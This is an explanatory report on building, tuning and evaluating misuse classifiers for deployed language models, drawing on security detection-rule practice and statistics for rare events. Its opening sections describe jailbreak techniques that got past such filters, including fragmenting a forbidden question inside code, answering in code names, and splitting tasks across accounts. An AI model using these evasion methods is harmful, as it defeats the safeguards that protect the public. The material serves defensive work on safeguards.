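# Updating Misuse Classifiers for Deployed AI Against Adaptive Attackers

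## What misuse classifiers do and how they fail

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harmful use. Harmful uses include seeking help with biological or chemical weapons, computer break-ins, malware and spam. Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, run these classifiers alongside the model and act on the scores during the conversation. The classifier is often a smaller language model trained only for this task.

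The companies also train the main model to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's Gemini models, describes this training as still too weak to prevent all misuse, and separate filters as standard for the most advanced models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The model resisted 14% of the attempts with refusal training alone and 95% with filters added. The 14% makes the model look weaker than it was in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test set from attack techniques and discarded every prompt that failed against a model with no refusal training. Models have also improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra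 on the company's own set of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI still runs filters as well.

### Where a filter sits

The simplest place to filter is the request. An input classifier scores the prompt before the model writes anything, so a user whose prompt is blocked gets no output from the model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks go beyond what the user types to cover files, web search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger a block with text they didn't write.

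An output classifier scores the model's answer. In the system Sharma and colleagues built, it scores the answer again after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the company can cut off an answer partway through.

Input and output classifiers each miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them, so the input classifier had no harmful sentence to score. Other testers got the model to answer in code names, with chemical reagents listed as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless by itself. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it.

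Some misuse doesn't show up in any single exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among its threats a user who splits a harmful task into individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts. For cases like this, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes slower monitoring, in which software summarizes separate interactions and then searches the summaries for signs of account-level misuse.

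### From a score to a decision

A misuse classifier produces a score, sometimes with a category. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, defines a classifier as an algorithm that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score above which the company acts.

In Sharma and colleagues' system, the score on a partial answer estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on wrongly blocked traffic. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the filters could add at most half a percentage point of false alarms. On single-turn WildChat queries, the limit was 5%. These limits are a judgment about how much trouble for harmless users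 a company will accept to catch more attacks.

Several things can happen once a score crosses the threshold:

- The company can block the request before any answer appears, or stop the answer midway.
- It can use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. A flagged biology question to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, goes to Claude Opus 5.
- It can steer the answer. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions to the model's hidden prompt when a filter detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.
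- It can pass the exchange to a second, more expensive classifier, or to a human reviewer.
- It can act on the account, with a warning, a ban or stricter treatment from then on. OpenAI applies a broader set of cyber refusals to accounts that it assesses as higher risk.

How severely a company responds to a flagged request can depend on how much it trusts the filter. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, says that Anthropic charges customers for requests its biology filter refuses before any output, to deter mass probing, but not for requests its cybersecurity filter refuses at the same stage. According to the page, it charges for the biology refusals because it measures few false alarms in that area.

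A system can fail to fully block a harmful answer even when its classifier scores the answer correctly. During tests of the 2025 system, one participant appeared to have beaten the filters completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of which are misuse, and its filter flags 500. The figures are invented, but a flag rate this size is realistic.

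| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 999,480 | 999,500 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 420 harmless exchanges that the filter flagged are false positives. The 20 harmful ones it let through are misses, or false negatives. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse, here 0.01%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, here 0.05%. Recall is the share of misuse that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are misuse, here 80 out of 500, or 16%.

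So a filter that catches four in five attacks and flags only one harmless exchange in about 2,400 is still wrong in most of its flags, because attacks are rare. Their rarity also makes the phrase "false positive rate" easy to misread. In the usual statistical sense, it is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags, which here is 420 out of 999,900, or about 0.04%. Someone who reads it as the share of flags that are mistaken will expect 84%.

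Of these quantities, only the flag rate comes directly from the service's records. The rest require labels, which are judgements by a person or a model on whether each exchange was misuse. The 20 misses are unlabelled, among nearly a million other exchanges. A low flag rate by itself could mean that the classifier flags little besides misuse or that it fails to detect misuse.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the company lowers it, the filter might catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 4,905 harmless exchanges. Recall rises to 95%, precision falls below 2%, and each additional attack caught brings about 300 more false positives. If the company raises it, the filter might catch 50 attacks with 50 false positives. Precision rises to 50%, but half the attacks get through. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A single miss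 may matter less than it seems. OpenAI works on the hypothesis that someone pursuing a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries more about persistent probing than about one answer that gets past one layer of defense. A company that fears misses most may deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin.

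Retraining is different because it changes the scores themselves. If the new filter separates harmful from harmless exchanges more cleanly, both errors can fall together. The first filters that Sharma and colleagues gave outside testers blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical use. The team then wrote a much longer description of permitted content, generated more varied training examples from it and reset the thresholds. The improved version blocked about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded against it. The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on blocked traffic, because the attacks came from people who had been working against the earlier version, and nobody had yet tried to break the new one.

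### Why filters change after release

New attacks are the most obvious reason. In the 2025 trial, testers spent over 3,000 estimated hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues later tested a system of the same general design and found four. The later system had to be usable, and its designers had set it to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat traffic, so the difference probably reflects both a looser filter and better attackers. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two of the attacks from this work cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers took the gap between those two results as a worrying sign that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

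A filter can also become too weak because the model behind it has become more capable. Claude Opus 5 has no fallback for biology questions. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 stricter filters because it is more capable in biology, so a virology question that Opus 5 answers may be diverted on Opus 5.5. OpenAI has also strengthened its cyber filters with each launch since February 2026.

Labels can also become wrong when a company changes its own rules. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of its models to develop competing ones, and Anthropic has a filter category for such requests, alongside those for weapons and hacking. When a company adds or redefines a category like this, an exchange labeled harmless last month may now count as misuse, even though neither the traffic nor the attackers have changed.

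The last reason is that the filter keeps blocking harmless users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, and later narrowed the filter. Even a filter that starts out well placed may drift, meaning that it loses accuracy as the traffic or the attacks change.

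### The stages of a change

A detection rule is any test, from a text pattern to a trained classifier, that raises an alert or triggers a block. A change to a detection rule can pass through eight stages.

1. *Proposal.* Someone states what the new or altered rule should catch and on what evidence, such as a reported bypass or a run of complaints.
2. *Test on past data.* Engineers run the rule over stored exchanges and known attacks. OpenAI repeats the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that its defences still cover them.
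3. *Shadow mode.* The rule runs on live traffic and the company records its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran a new filter this way through December 2025.
4. *Staged release.* The company turns the rule on for a small share of traffic and widens it if no fault appears.
5. *Enforcement.* The rule takes effect on all the traffic it was meant for.
6. *Monitoring.* Staff watch the flag rate, user complaints, samples of flagged exchanges and reports of new bypasses.
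7. *Revision.* Engineers move the threshold, retrain the classifier or narrow its scope, and the altered rule goes back to testing.
8. *Retirement.* The company switches off a rule that no longer earns its cost or that a better one has replaced.

The order of the stages depends on what each can reveal. Past data contain only attacks that people had already thought of. Shadow mode adds current traffic, including the odd but harmless requests that a test set leaves out. Neither stage shows how attackers will respond to being blocked, because neither blocks them. Their response can be observed only after release, when mistakes also begin to affect real users.

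### Shadow mode and silent enforcement

People use "hidden" filtering to mean two different practices. In shadow mode, the rule does not change the answer the user gets. In silent enforcement, the system acts on the rule's result without telling the user, who may get a worse answer and assume it is the model's best.

Claude Fable 5 launched with silent enforcement for requests related to developing advanced language models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog in June 2026, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to build because attackers can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said invisible safeguards can be narrower and ship sooner, with very few false positives. The company called its choice of invisible safeguards the wrong tradeoff and made the fallbacks visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives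 while it refined the filters.

Anthropic's argument has some force, because an attacker who sees no block learns less. But outsiders can't easily check the claim of very few false positives, and silent enforcement makes it harder for Anthropic to check too. The company relies partly on users' reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its filters, and users can't report a block they never saw. Shadow mode produces no complaints either, so engineers have to label a sample of the recorded flags themselves to measure its precision.

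## How established security systems trial, monitor and retire detection rules

Companies that guard networks, websites and email used shadow mode and staged release long before anyone filtered a language model. Their product documentation describes settings for trying a rule on live traffic and a careful path from trial to blocking. But in published interviews and alert logs, the teams that run these rules mostly rely on a cruder test of whether a rule produces too many unhelpful alerts.

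### Trial modes in common products

A web application firewall inspects requests on their way to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. In AWS WAF, Amazon's version, the site's operator gives each rule an action, such as Block or Count. When a request matches a rule set to Count, the firewall records the match and checks the request against the remaining rules, which can still block it. The operator can view the totals as graphs, inspect a sample of matching requests or store full logs. If the matches are attacks, the operator changes the action to Block, first narrowing the rule if it also matches requests from ordinary customers.

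ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine, has one switch that controls the whole rule set. In its detection-only setting, the engine evaluates every rule and logs the matches but blocks nothing. The sample configuration file uses this setting, so an administrator who follows it starts in shadow mode. The administrator reads the log, writes exceptions for legitimate requests, and turns blocking on when the remaining matches look like attacks.

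Microsoft's attack surface reduction rules run on Windows computers and stop behavior that malware often depends on, such as a Word document launching another program. In audit mode, the computer records an event each time a rule would have blocked something. Security staff review these events from across the organization to find business software that the rule would break. They exclude that software and then switch the rule to blocking. Many of the rules also have a warn mode, in which the user sees the block and can override it.

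DMARC, an email authentication standard, lets the owner of a domain tell other mail systems what to do with messages that claim to come from the domain but fail its checks. Under the policy "none", receiving systems treat these messages as they otherwise would. Many of them also send the owner regular summaries, which list the servers that sent mail in the domain's name and whether the messages passed. The owner uses the summaries to find forgotten legitimate senders, such as a payroll service, and fixes their settings before changing the policy to "quarantine" or "reject". The original standard also let the owner apply the stricter policy to a chosen percentage of failing mail, which is a form of staged release.

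In all four systems a person decides when to start blocking, and none sets a false positive limit that a rule must meet first. The decision is easiest with DMARC, because a domain owner can in principle list every legitimate sender and check each failure against the list. A firewall operator has to guess what the sender of a suspicious request wanted, as does an AI company reading a flagged question about viruses. The firewall and Windows logs contain only what a rule matched, so operators can use them to find false positives but not misses.

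### Staged release and the CrowdStrike failure

A rule that only collects data can still do damage. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to customers' Windows computers to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The update crashed the computers that loaded it. TechTarget's news article *CrowdStrike* reports that the outage disrupted organizations including hospitals and airlines, and gives Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines.

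CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The company's sensor, the program it runs on each machine, consists of fixed code plus a stream of small files that contain detection rules. In February 2024 the company added a template for rules about the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. The template defined 21 fields for rules to match, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

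Nobody noticed, because the tests and the early rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read one. One of the two rules released on July 19 required a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows, because part of the sensor runs in the operating system's core.

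Before release, CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template, run automated tests with 12 fixed cases, and checked each new rule with a separate program, the validator. But the validator was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike's preliminary review (2024) gives three reasons for sending the July rules straight to production, none of which involved running them in an actual sensor. The template had been tested before its first use in March, the company trusted the validator, and earlier rules of the same type had worked.

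CrowdStrike already released the sensor's code in stages. New versions went to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rule files skipped these stages. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data and designed them to go out quickly when threats changed.

Since the failure, the company has put each new rule through a small trial, known as canary testing, before releasing it to successively larger groups of machines, called rings. It waits at each ring to collect data before going further, and it can withdraw the rule if it sees crashes, slow machines or a jump in false positives. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

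CrowdStrike withdrew the July update after 78 minutes. That protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but staff had to repair the crashed machines, at first by hand. Ten days later, the number of sensors online had returned to about 99% of its earlier level, which is within the normal weekly variation. Staged release would very probably have confined the damage to the first ring, because a machine crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a message of the relevant type. Staged release would do much less against a rule that misses half the attacks it was written for, because machines with that rule keep running normally and a day of data from the first ring would show no problem.

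### One rule from draft to removal

Security teams need a record of which stage each detection rule has reached. Sigma is an open format for writing detection rules as text files, which software can translate for different log-search products. Each file can carry one of five status values: experimental, test, stable, deprecated or unsupported. The following example shows how a rule might move through them. Its early steps come from *Streamlining detection engineering in security operation centers*, an article on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, and its later steps are invented.

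Some malware creates a lock file on the computer it infects so that two copies don't run at once. An engineer drafts a rule that raises an alert whenever a program creates a lock file in a certain system folder. The engineer marks the draft *experimental* to warn other users that it may be noisy or wrong. The engineer then finds that the organization's containers (isolated packages of software) create lock files in the same folder all day, and adds a filter to ignore them.

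With the filter in place, the engineer changes the status to *test*, meaning the rule is nearly settled but may need more tuning. After some weeks with few false positives, the engineer marks it *stable*, or fit for production use. A year later, a colleague writes a rule that detects the malware by several kinds of behavior at once. The old rule becomes *deprecated*, and its file links to the replacement. A rule is *unsupported* if it can't run as written, for example because it needs a data field missing from the organization's logs.

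The status is only a label, so someone has to update it and make sure that the live system matches it. In assessments of security teams, Kaspersky's consultants often found no structured process for checking deployments, and they saw well-designed rules fail because staff had deployed them incorrectly. They recommend that one team own a rule from analysis to release. If a different team installs the rules, one team may see raw logs while the other sees logs that the search product has rearranged.

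The consultants also recommend keeping a central record of each rule's status, the severity of the threat, the likelihood that an alert is real, the research behind the rule, its known false positives and the steps for investigating an alert. They want people outside the team that owns the rules to test whether the whole set works. Their company sells such assessments, and the article doesn't say how many organizations the advice is based on. But six of the 17 practitioners in the interview study below also asked for better documentation of this kind, including a history of changes to each rule.

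### How teams notice that a rule is failing

Most research on detection rules in use concerns network intrusion detection. A sensor compares network traffic with a set of rules and sends alerts to a security operations center (SOC), the team that reads them and investigates the serious ones. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage such rules at nine organizations between June 2020 and March 2022. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it produced, and 16 mentioned false positives, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern.

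Analysts have to look at every alert, and too many can overload both the staff and the database. In one case, a commercial supplier wrote a rule that treated all use of an outdated Windows file-sharing protocol as malicious. Many companies still used the protocol legitimately, and an analyst said the rule "broke everything" when it reached production.

One organization tries out new rules on the networks of several of its largest customers. If a rule raises no alerts there, the team considers it well written and puts it into production. The team reasons that the threat may be too rare to appear during a short trial, so it can't measure how much the rule catches and checks only that the rule doesn't raise too many alerts. The trial can reveal false positives but can't measure recall, because a rule that could never match anything due to a mistake in its pattern would also raise no alerts.

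Teams accept more false alerts when the threat is serious. One incident responder was willing to accept a false positive rate of 50% for a rule that caught malicious behavior early. The manager of another security operations center said his team writes rules quickly for newly discovered threats and tolerates the extra false alerts.

Security operations centers (SOCs) accept fewer false positives from rules that block traffic, since each one interrupts a customer's business. A SOC at a shipping company runs blocking and alert-only rules side by side, and switches a blocking rule to alert-only if it makes too many mistakes. Alert-only, or shadow, mode is therefore also used for rules that have failed in enforcement. A government SOC had given up blocking altogether, partly because its rules kept dropping legitimate traffic.

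Vermeer and colleagues found almost no comparable response to missed attacks. When a rule misses an attack, the team has no alert to examine, so it learns about the gap from a breach or from news of attacks elsewhere. Participants generally believed they were catching the threats that mattered, but they had little experience of misses that could have corrected that belief. Seven of the 17 participants worked for a single company, so the figures can't be read as rates for the industry.

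Even the number of false positives depends on how people define the term. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21, from seven SOCs, mostly in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools often missed attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate.

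The interviews suggest that much of that 99% comes from rules working correctly. Some analysts separated false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule matches exactly what its writer intended but the activity is legitimate in that organization. For example, a rule for vulnerable versions of Java fires constantly at companies that have chosen to keep running them.

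A team should rewrite a rule that causes false alarms, but for a benign trigger it can add an exception for one customer and leave the rule alone. One customer sold a product with "drop table" in its name, which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because the customer still needed protection from real attacks of that type. When a biology filter flags a virologist's question about a dangerous virus, the alert is closer to a benign trigger than to a false alarm.

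Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most reported false positives are benign triggers, but they rely on interviews and did not label any alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one SOC between 2018 and 2022 for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. In slides on the study, Yang (2024) identifies the site as a US supercomputing center and compares the alerts with its 227 reports of true attacks, which go back to 2002. Confirmed attacks are clearly scarce, but dividing the reports by the alerts doesn't give the precision of the rules, because a single attack can cause many alerts.

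Analysts' verdicts can also be wrong. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 SOC employees whether real alarms from their own workplace pointed to true security problems. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct reason. The 83% is a rough figure because only 12 people took part, but if about one verdict in six is wrong, a team that tunes its rules to those verdicts will sometimes loosen a good rule or keep a bad one. An unexplained verdict also gives the rule's author little information for improving the rule.

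### What a long record of rule changes shows

What staff say in interviews about managing rules can be checked against the history of the rules. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) examines the archives of a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. The archives held about 130,000 rules from four sets, three commercial and one written in-house, with the in-house history running from 2008 to 2021. The researchers linked the rules to 62 million alerts and 150,000 investigated incidents from 2009 to 2018. They also interviewed seven of the company's staff, apparently the same seven as in the 2023 study, so the two sets of interviews are probably not independent.

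About 85% of the rules never raised an alert. Only 672 rules, 0.5% of the total, produced 80% of all alerts, and 89 of those 672 contributed to an incident that analysts investigated. Analysts considered 1.2% of alerts worth investigating. The 85% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers note that some commercial rules may have been added and removed before their archive began, which would make the true share higher. But the archive also continues for about three years after the alert logs end, so rules added in those years had no chance to register an alert and may inflate the figure.

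The company tested many of its own rules before using them and deleted 26% of those during testing. Commercial rules went directly into production because the company assumed the supplier had checked them. The benefit of longer testing wasn't clear. Among tested rules that later took part in incidents, the median time in testing was 11 days. The median was 16 days for those whose incidents were all real, which may mean that longer testing helps, but only 21% of all rules with that record had been tested.

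False positives prompted the company to change its rules. In-house rules with at least one false positive incident received an average of 1.74 meaningful updates each, compared with 0.88 for rules whose incidents were all real. Staff updated the rules with false positives in a median of 13 days. In a random sample of 50 updates to in-house rules, 36% made the rule more specific and 10% made it more general. When the company changed how widely a rule matched, it therefore usually accepted less coverage to get fewer alerts, as one would expect from a team that sees false positives every day but almost never sees the attacks it misses.

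NCC Group's *Ruling the rules*, a summary of the research, identifies the in-house rules as the work of the Dutch security company Fox-IT. These rules made up about 3% of the collection but appeared in 27% of the incidents that proved real. Their average precision was 0.74, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for the two commercial suppliers' rules. However, the researchers calculated precision only from investigated incidents. This leaves out the 98.8% of alerts that nobody investigated, so a rule's precision over all alerts could be far lower.

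The paper also gives conflicting figures for false positives. The abstract gives a rate of 16% of incidents, but a table lists only 69,471 of 150,437 incidents (46%) as real. By the paper's definitions, nearly all the rest should be false positives.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a later study, examines how teams write rules rather than how they manage them. It uses alerts and incident reports from two large customers of a commercial SOC to compare rules that helped detect incidents with rules that mainly produced noise. The study starts from the premise that no practical guideline existed for writing good rules. That fits the earlier interviews, in which experienced staff described writing rules as a matter of intuition.

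### Grounds for retiring a rule

Teams remove rules most readily when they produce too many false alerts. An analyst in the 2022 study said that the company tended to delete rules only if they were flooding the SOC. The owner of a rule can often avoid removing it by narrowing it, adding an exception or switching it from blocking to alert-only. If the rule is commercial, the supplier's next update would overwrite any edits, so teams generally turn it off and lose whatever it caught.

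Security teams also retire rules when the threat has disappeared. This is clearest for rules that list the internet addresses of attackers' servers, because attackers abandon these addresses and someone harmless may take them over. One commercial supplier in the 2022 study deleted such rules in bulk from time to time, but an interviewee in the 2023 study still found addresses three or four years old in rules that his organization paid for. Of seven organizations that tailored their rules to particular networks, five also removed a rule once the client no longer ran the software it protected.

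A team can also retire a rule because a better one covers the same threat. Sigma marks such rules as deprecated. The safe way to do this is to run both rules for a while and check what only the old one catches. Vermeer and colleagues found almost no overlap between different suppliers' rule sets in the archive, which suggests that true duplicates are rare across suppliers. But they compared the text of the rules and the addresses in them, a method that would miss two rules that detect the same attack in different ways.

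The hardest case is a rule that has produced no true alerts. It may seem useless, but its silence can have several causes:

- The threat has disappeared, or never reached this network.
- The threat is real but rare. Among 50 rules that the 2022 researchers sampled from the 672 noisiest, 28% had been quiet until a single event set them off, in some cases thousands of times in a day.
- The rule is broken. Kaspersky's consultants found correctly written rules that could never fire because the logs lacked a field they needed.
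- Attackers have changed their method just enough to avoid the pattern.
- The rule works as a deterrent. Attackers know that the old method fails and will return to it if the rule goes.

A detection rule may produce no alerts because it is broken, because attackers are absent, or because the rule deters them. A team can check whether the rule is broken by sending a harmless imitation of the attack through the live system and seeing if an alert appears. If the rule works, the team still has to find out whether attackers are absent or deterred. Reports from networks without the rule can help, as can switching the rule from blocking to alert-only so that it records any attackers who come back. However, those attacks will succeed, and attackers may take weeks to notice that the block has gone.

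None of these studies tested whether rules deter attackers. Deterrence is less likely in most of the systems they cover, because those systems only raise alerts, which attackers can't see and so have no reason to react to. A rule that visibly blocks attackers gives them a reason to change their behavior, so if it stops firing, that is weaker evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

Some network teams avoid the problem by keeping rules that produce no alerts. In the 2023 study, four organizations kept old rules if they considered the threat serious enough. An analyst in the 2022 study preferred to leave old rules active because an attacker might still use an old version of a tool. Keeping them usually adds little burden. A single sensor at the analyst's company ran more than 65,000 rules, and of the nine organizations in the 2023 study, only two with very fast networks worried about the total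 number of rules. Reviewing thousands of old rules by hand would take more staff time than leaving them on. The five organizations that removed outdated rules had smaller sets, which may be why they were able to review them.

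## Measuring errors when misuse is rare and labels are imperfect

Measuring precision and recall requires labels, unlike counting alerts, which is what most security teams do. When misuse is rare, a small error in the labels can be larger than the quantity the company is trying to measure.

### Why most flags are wrong

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that when intrusions are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. His example is a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure drops to 58%. But if it catches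 every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real, and security staff get about 100 false alarms a day.

The same calculation, an application of Bayes' theorem, works for a misuse classifier. If *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

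In the rest of this section, the earlier invented service still has 1,000,000 exchanges and 100 cases of misuse, but its filter now catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 500 harmless exchanges. Recall is 90%, *f* is 0.05%, and precision is 90 out of 590, or about 15%. Catching the other ten cases would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 26%.

Precision also depends on what share of exchanges are misuse, even if the filter stays the same. If the number of attacks doubled and the filter still caught 90% of them, precision would rise to 26%. On a test set in which half the exchanges are misuse, the same filter would have a precision above 99.9%. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore almost no guide to precision on live traffic.

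Axelsson assumed his input values, and his evidence that operators stop trusting an unreliable alarm came from research on industrial plants. But the problem he described persisted. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious commands, reports far more false positives than its researchers expected. They preferred to have analysts sift through these rather than tune the detector further and risk missing attacks. That advice suits a system that only raises alerts, but it doesn't suit a filter that blocks automatically.

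### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The company in the example doesn't know that 90 of its 590 flags are misuse. It has to ask reviewers, who make mistakes. Suppose they are right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless exchanges. Hired labelers did about this well in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well automated judges recognize harmful answers, agreeing with the researchers on 95% of the 90 assignments checked.

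On average, these reviewers will recognize 85.5 of the 90 harmful exchanges and wrongly label 25 of the 500 harmless ones as misuse. They will report 110.5 cases of misuse among 590 flags, a precision of about 19% instead of the true 15%. The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out because more of the flagged exchanges are harmless than harmful.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of misuse among the flags and *p* the share that reviewers label as misuse. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a reviewer recognizes misuse (sensitivity) and *q*₀ the probability that a reviewer recognizes a harmless exchange (specificity). The reviewers' misuse labels consist of the misuse they recognize plus the harmless exchanges they get wrong:

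*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, that is (0.1873 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 0.1525, which is the true precision of about 15%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction when a language model does the labeling. They show that uncorrected labels overstate how often a rare category occurs and understate how often a common one does. If the error rates are equal on both classes, the labels overstate any category that makes up less than 50% of cases, as misuse nearly always does.

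The company also has to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, by giving reviewers a calibration set of exchanges whose labels it already trusts. This adds uncertainty. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges in the set, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% range for precision of roughly 10% to 21%. Because most flags are harmless, uncertainty about *q*₀ widens this range much more than uncertainty about *q*₁, so the company should use its next trusted labels on harmless exchanges. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels.

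The correction can matter a lot at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar criticisms, and estimated the model's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. With those values, the formula cuts a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

The correction becomes unreliable when reviewers are inaccurate. The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is 0.90 for reviewers who are right 95% of the time and 0.10 for reviewers who are right 55% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.10 multiplies the variance by 81. The security analysts in the triage study described earlier were right in 83% of cases. Reviewers with that accuracy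 on both classes would report a precision of 27%, and the correction could still recover the true figure, but with a wider range.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are as accurate on the live flags as on the calibration set. It remains valid if the proportion of misuse differs, since *q*₀ and *q*₁ describe each class separately, but not if the cases are harder. The harmless exchanges that a filter flags are the ones that look harmful, so they will probably confuse reviewers too. If specificity is 95% on ordinary traffic but 85% on flagged traffic, reviewers will label 27% of flags as misuse, and a correction that assumes 95% will give 25%, well above the true 15%. The calibration set for precision should therefore consist of flagged exchanges.

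### Looking for misses

The filter missed 10 harmful exchanges among the 999,410 it didn't flag. If the company draws a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges, the sample will contain 0.1 misses on average, so there is about a 90% chance that it contains none. The same reviewers will wrongly label about 500 of the 10,000 as misuse.

Taken at face value, those labels imply that 5% of unflagged traffic, or 50,000 exchanges, is misuse, and that recall is below 0.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the estimate of missed misuse to about zero, but chance variation in the reviewers' mistakes leaves a margin of error of about 4,700 exchanges either way. A slight error in *q*₀ also distorts the estimate. If the company believes its reviewers' specificity is 95% when it is really 94.9%, the corrected estimate will include about 1,100 misses that don't exist.

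Reviewers would probably be more than 95% accurate on unflagged traffic, because much of it is obviously harmless. But even at 99.9% accuracy, they would wrongly label 10 exchanges in the sample as misuse, while the expected number of real misses is 0.1. The company could send every positive label to a second and then a third reviewer. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, the 500 false labels expected at 95% accuracy would fall to 25 and then to about one. But the same unusual exchanges tend to fool different reviewers, so more than one false label would remain.

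Perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem either. If misses make up a share *m* of unflagged traffic, the probability of finding none in *n* random unflagged exchanges is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. If the company finds no misses in 10,000 exchanges, it can be 95% confident only that misses are below about 300 per million. If there were 300, the filter would have caught 90 of 390 attacks, a recall of 23%. The true recall is 90%, but the sample is too small to rule out 23%.

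To show that recall is at least 80%, the company would need to check a random sample of about 133,000 exchanges and find no misses. If the traffic contains 10 misses, a sample that large has only about a one in four chance of containing none.

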